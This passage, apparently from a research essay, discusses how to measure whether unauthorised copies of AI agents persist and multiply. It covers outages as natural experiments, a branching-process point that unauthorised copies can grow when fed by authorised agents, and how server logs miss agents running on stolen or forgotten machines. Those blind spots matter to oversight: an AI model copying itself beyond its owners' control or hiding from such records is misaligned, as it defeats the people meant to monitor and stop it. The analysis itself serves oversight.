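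Researchers could also learn from unplanned losses of support. When one model company has an outage or raises its prices, they could compare agents that depend on it with agents that use a rival. GPT-4o's withdrawal was a crude test of this kind for chatbot personas. But outages are usually short, and owners may repair or move their agents, so survival might reflect the owner's effort more than the agent's files.

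A rising number of agents would not by itself mean that they sustain themselves. Cadotte shows that unauthorised copies can increase without limit even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average, as long as a growing authorised population keeps producing new ones. Suppose each unauthorised copy leaves an average of 0.8 successors, and authorised agents add 100 unauthorised copies in one generation, 110 in the next and 10% more each generation after that. The number of unauthorised copies will eventually grow by 10% a generation too. If the additions stopped, it would shrink by a fifth each generation. Observers therefore need to know which copies came from authorised agents and which came from earlier unauthorised copies.

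The records would be least complete for the lineages that matter most. A company can log the agents that rent its servers under their owners' names, but an agent on a stolen or forgotten machine won't appear in those logs. If enforcement removed the registered agents first, the records could show the population declining while the unrecorded part grew.
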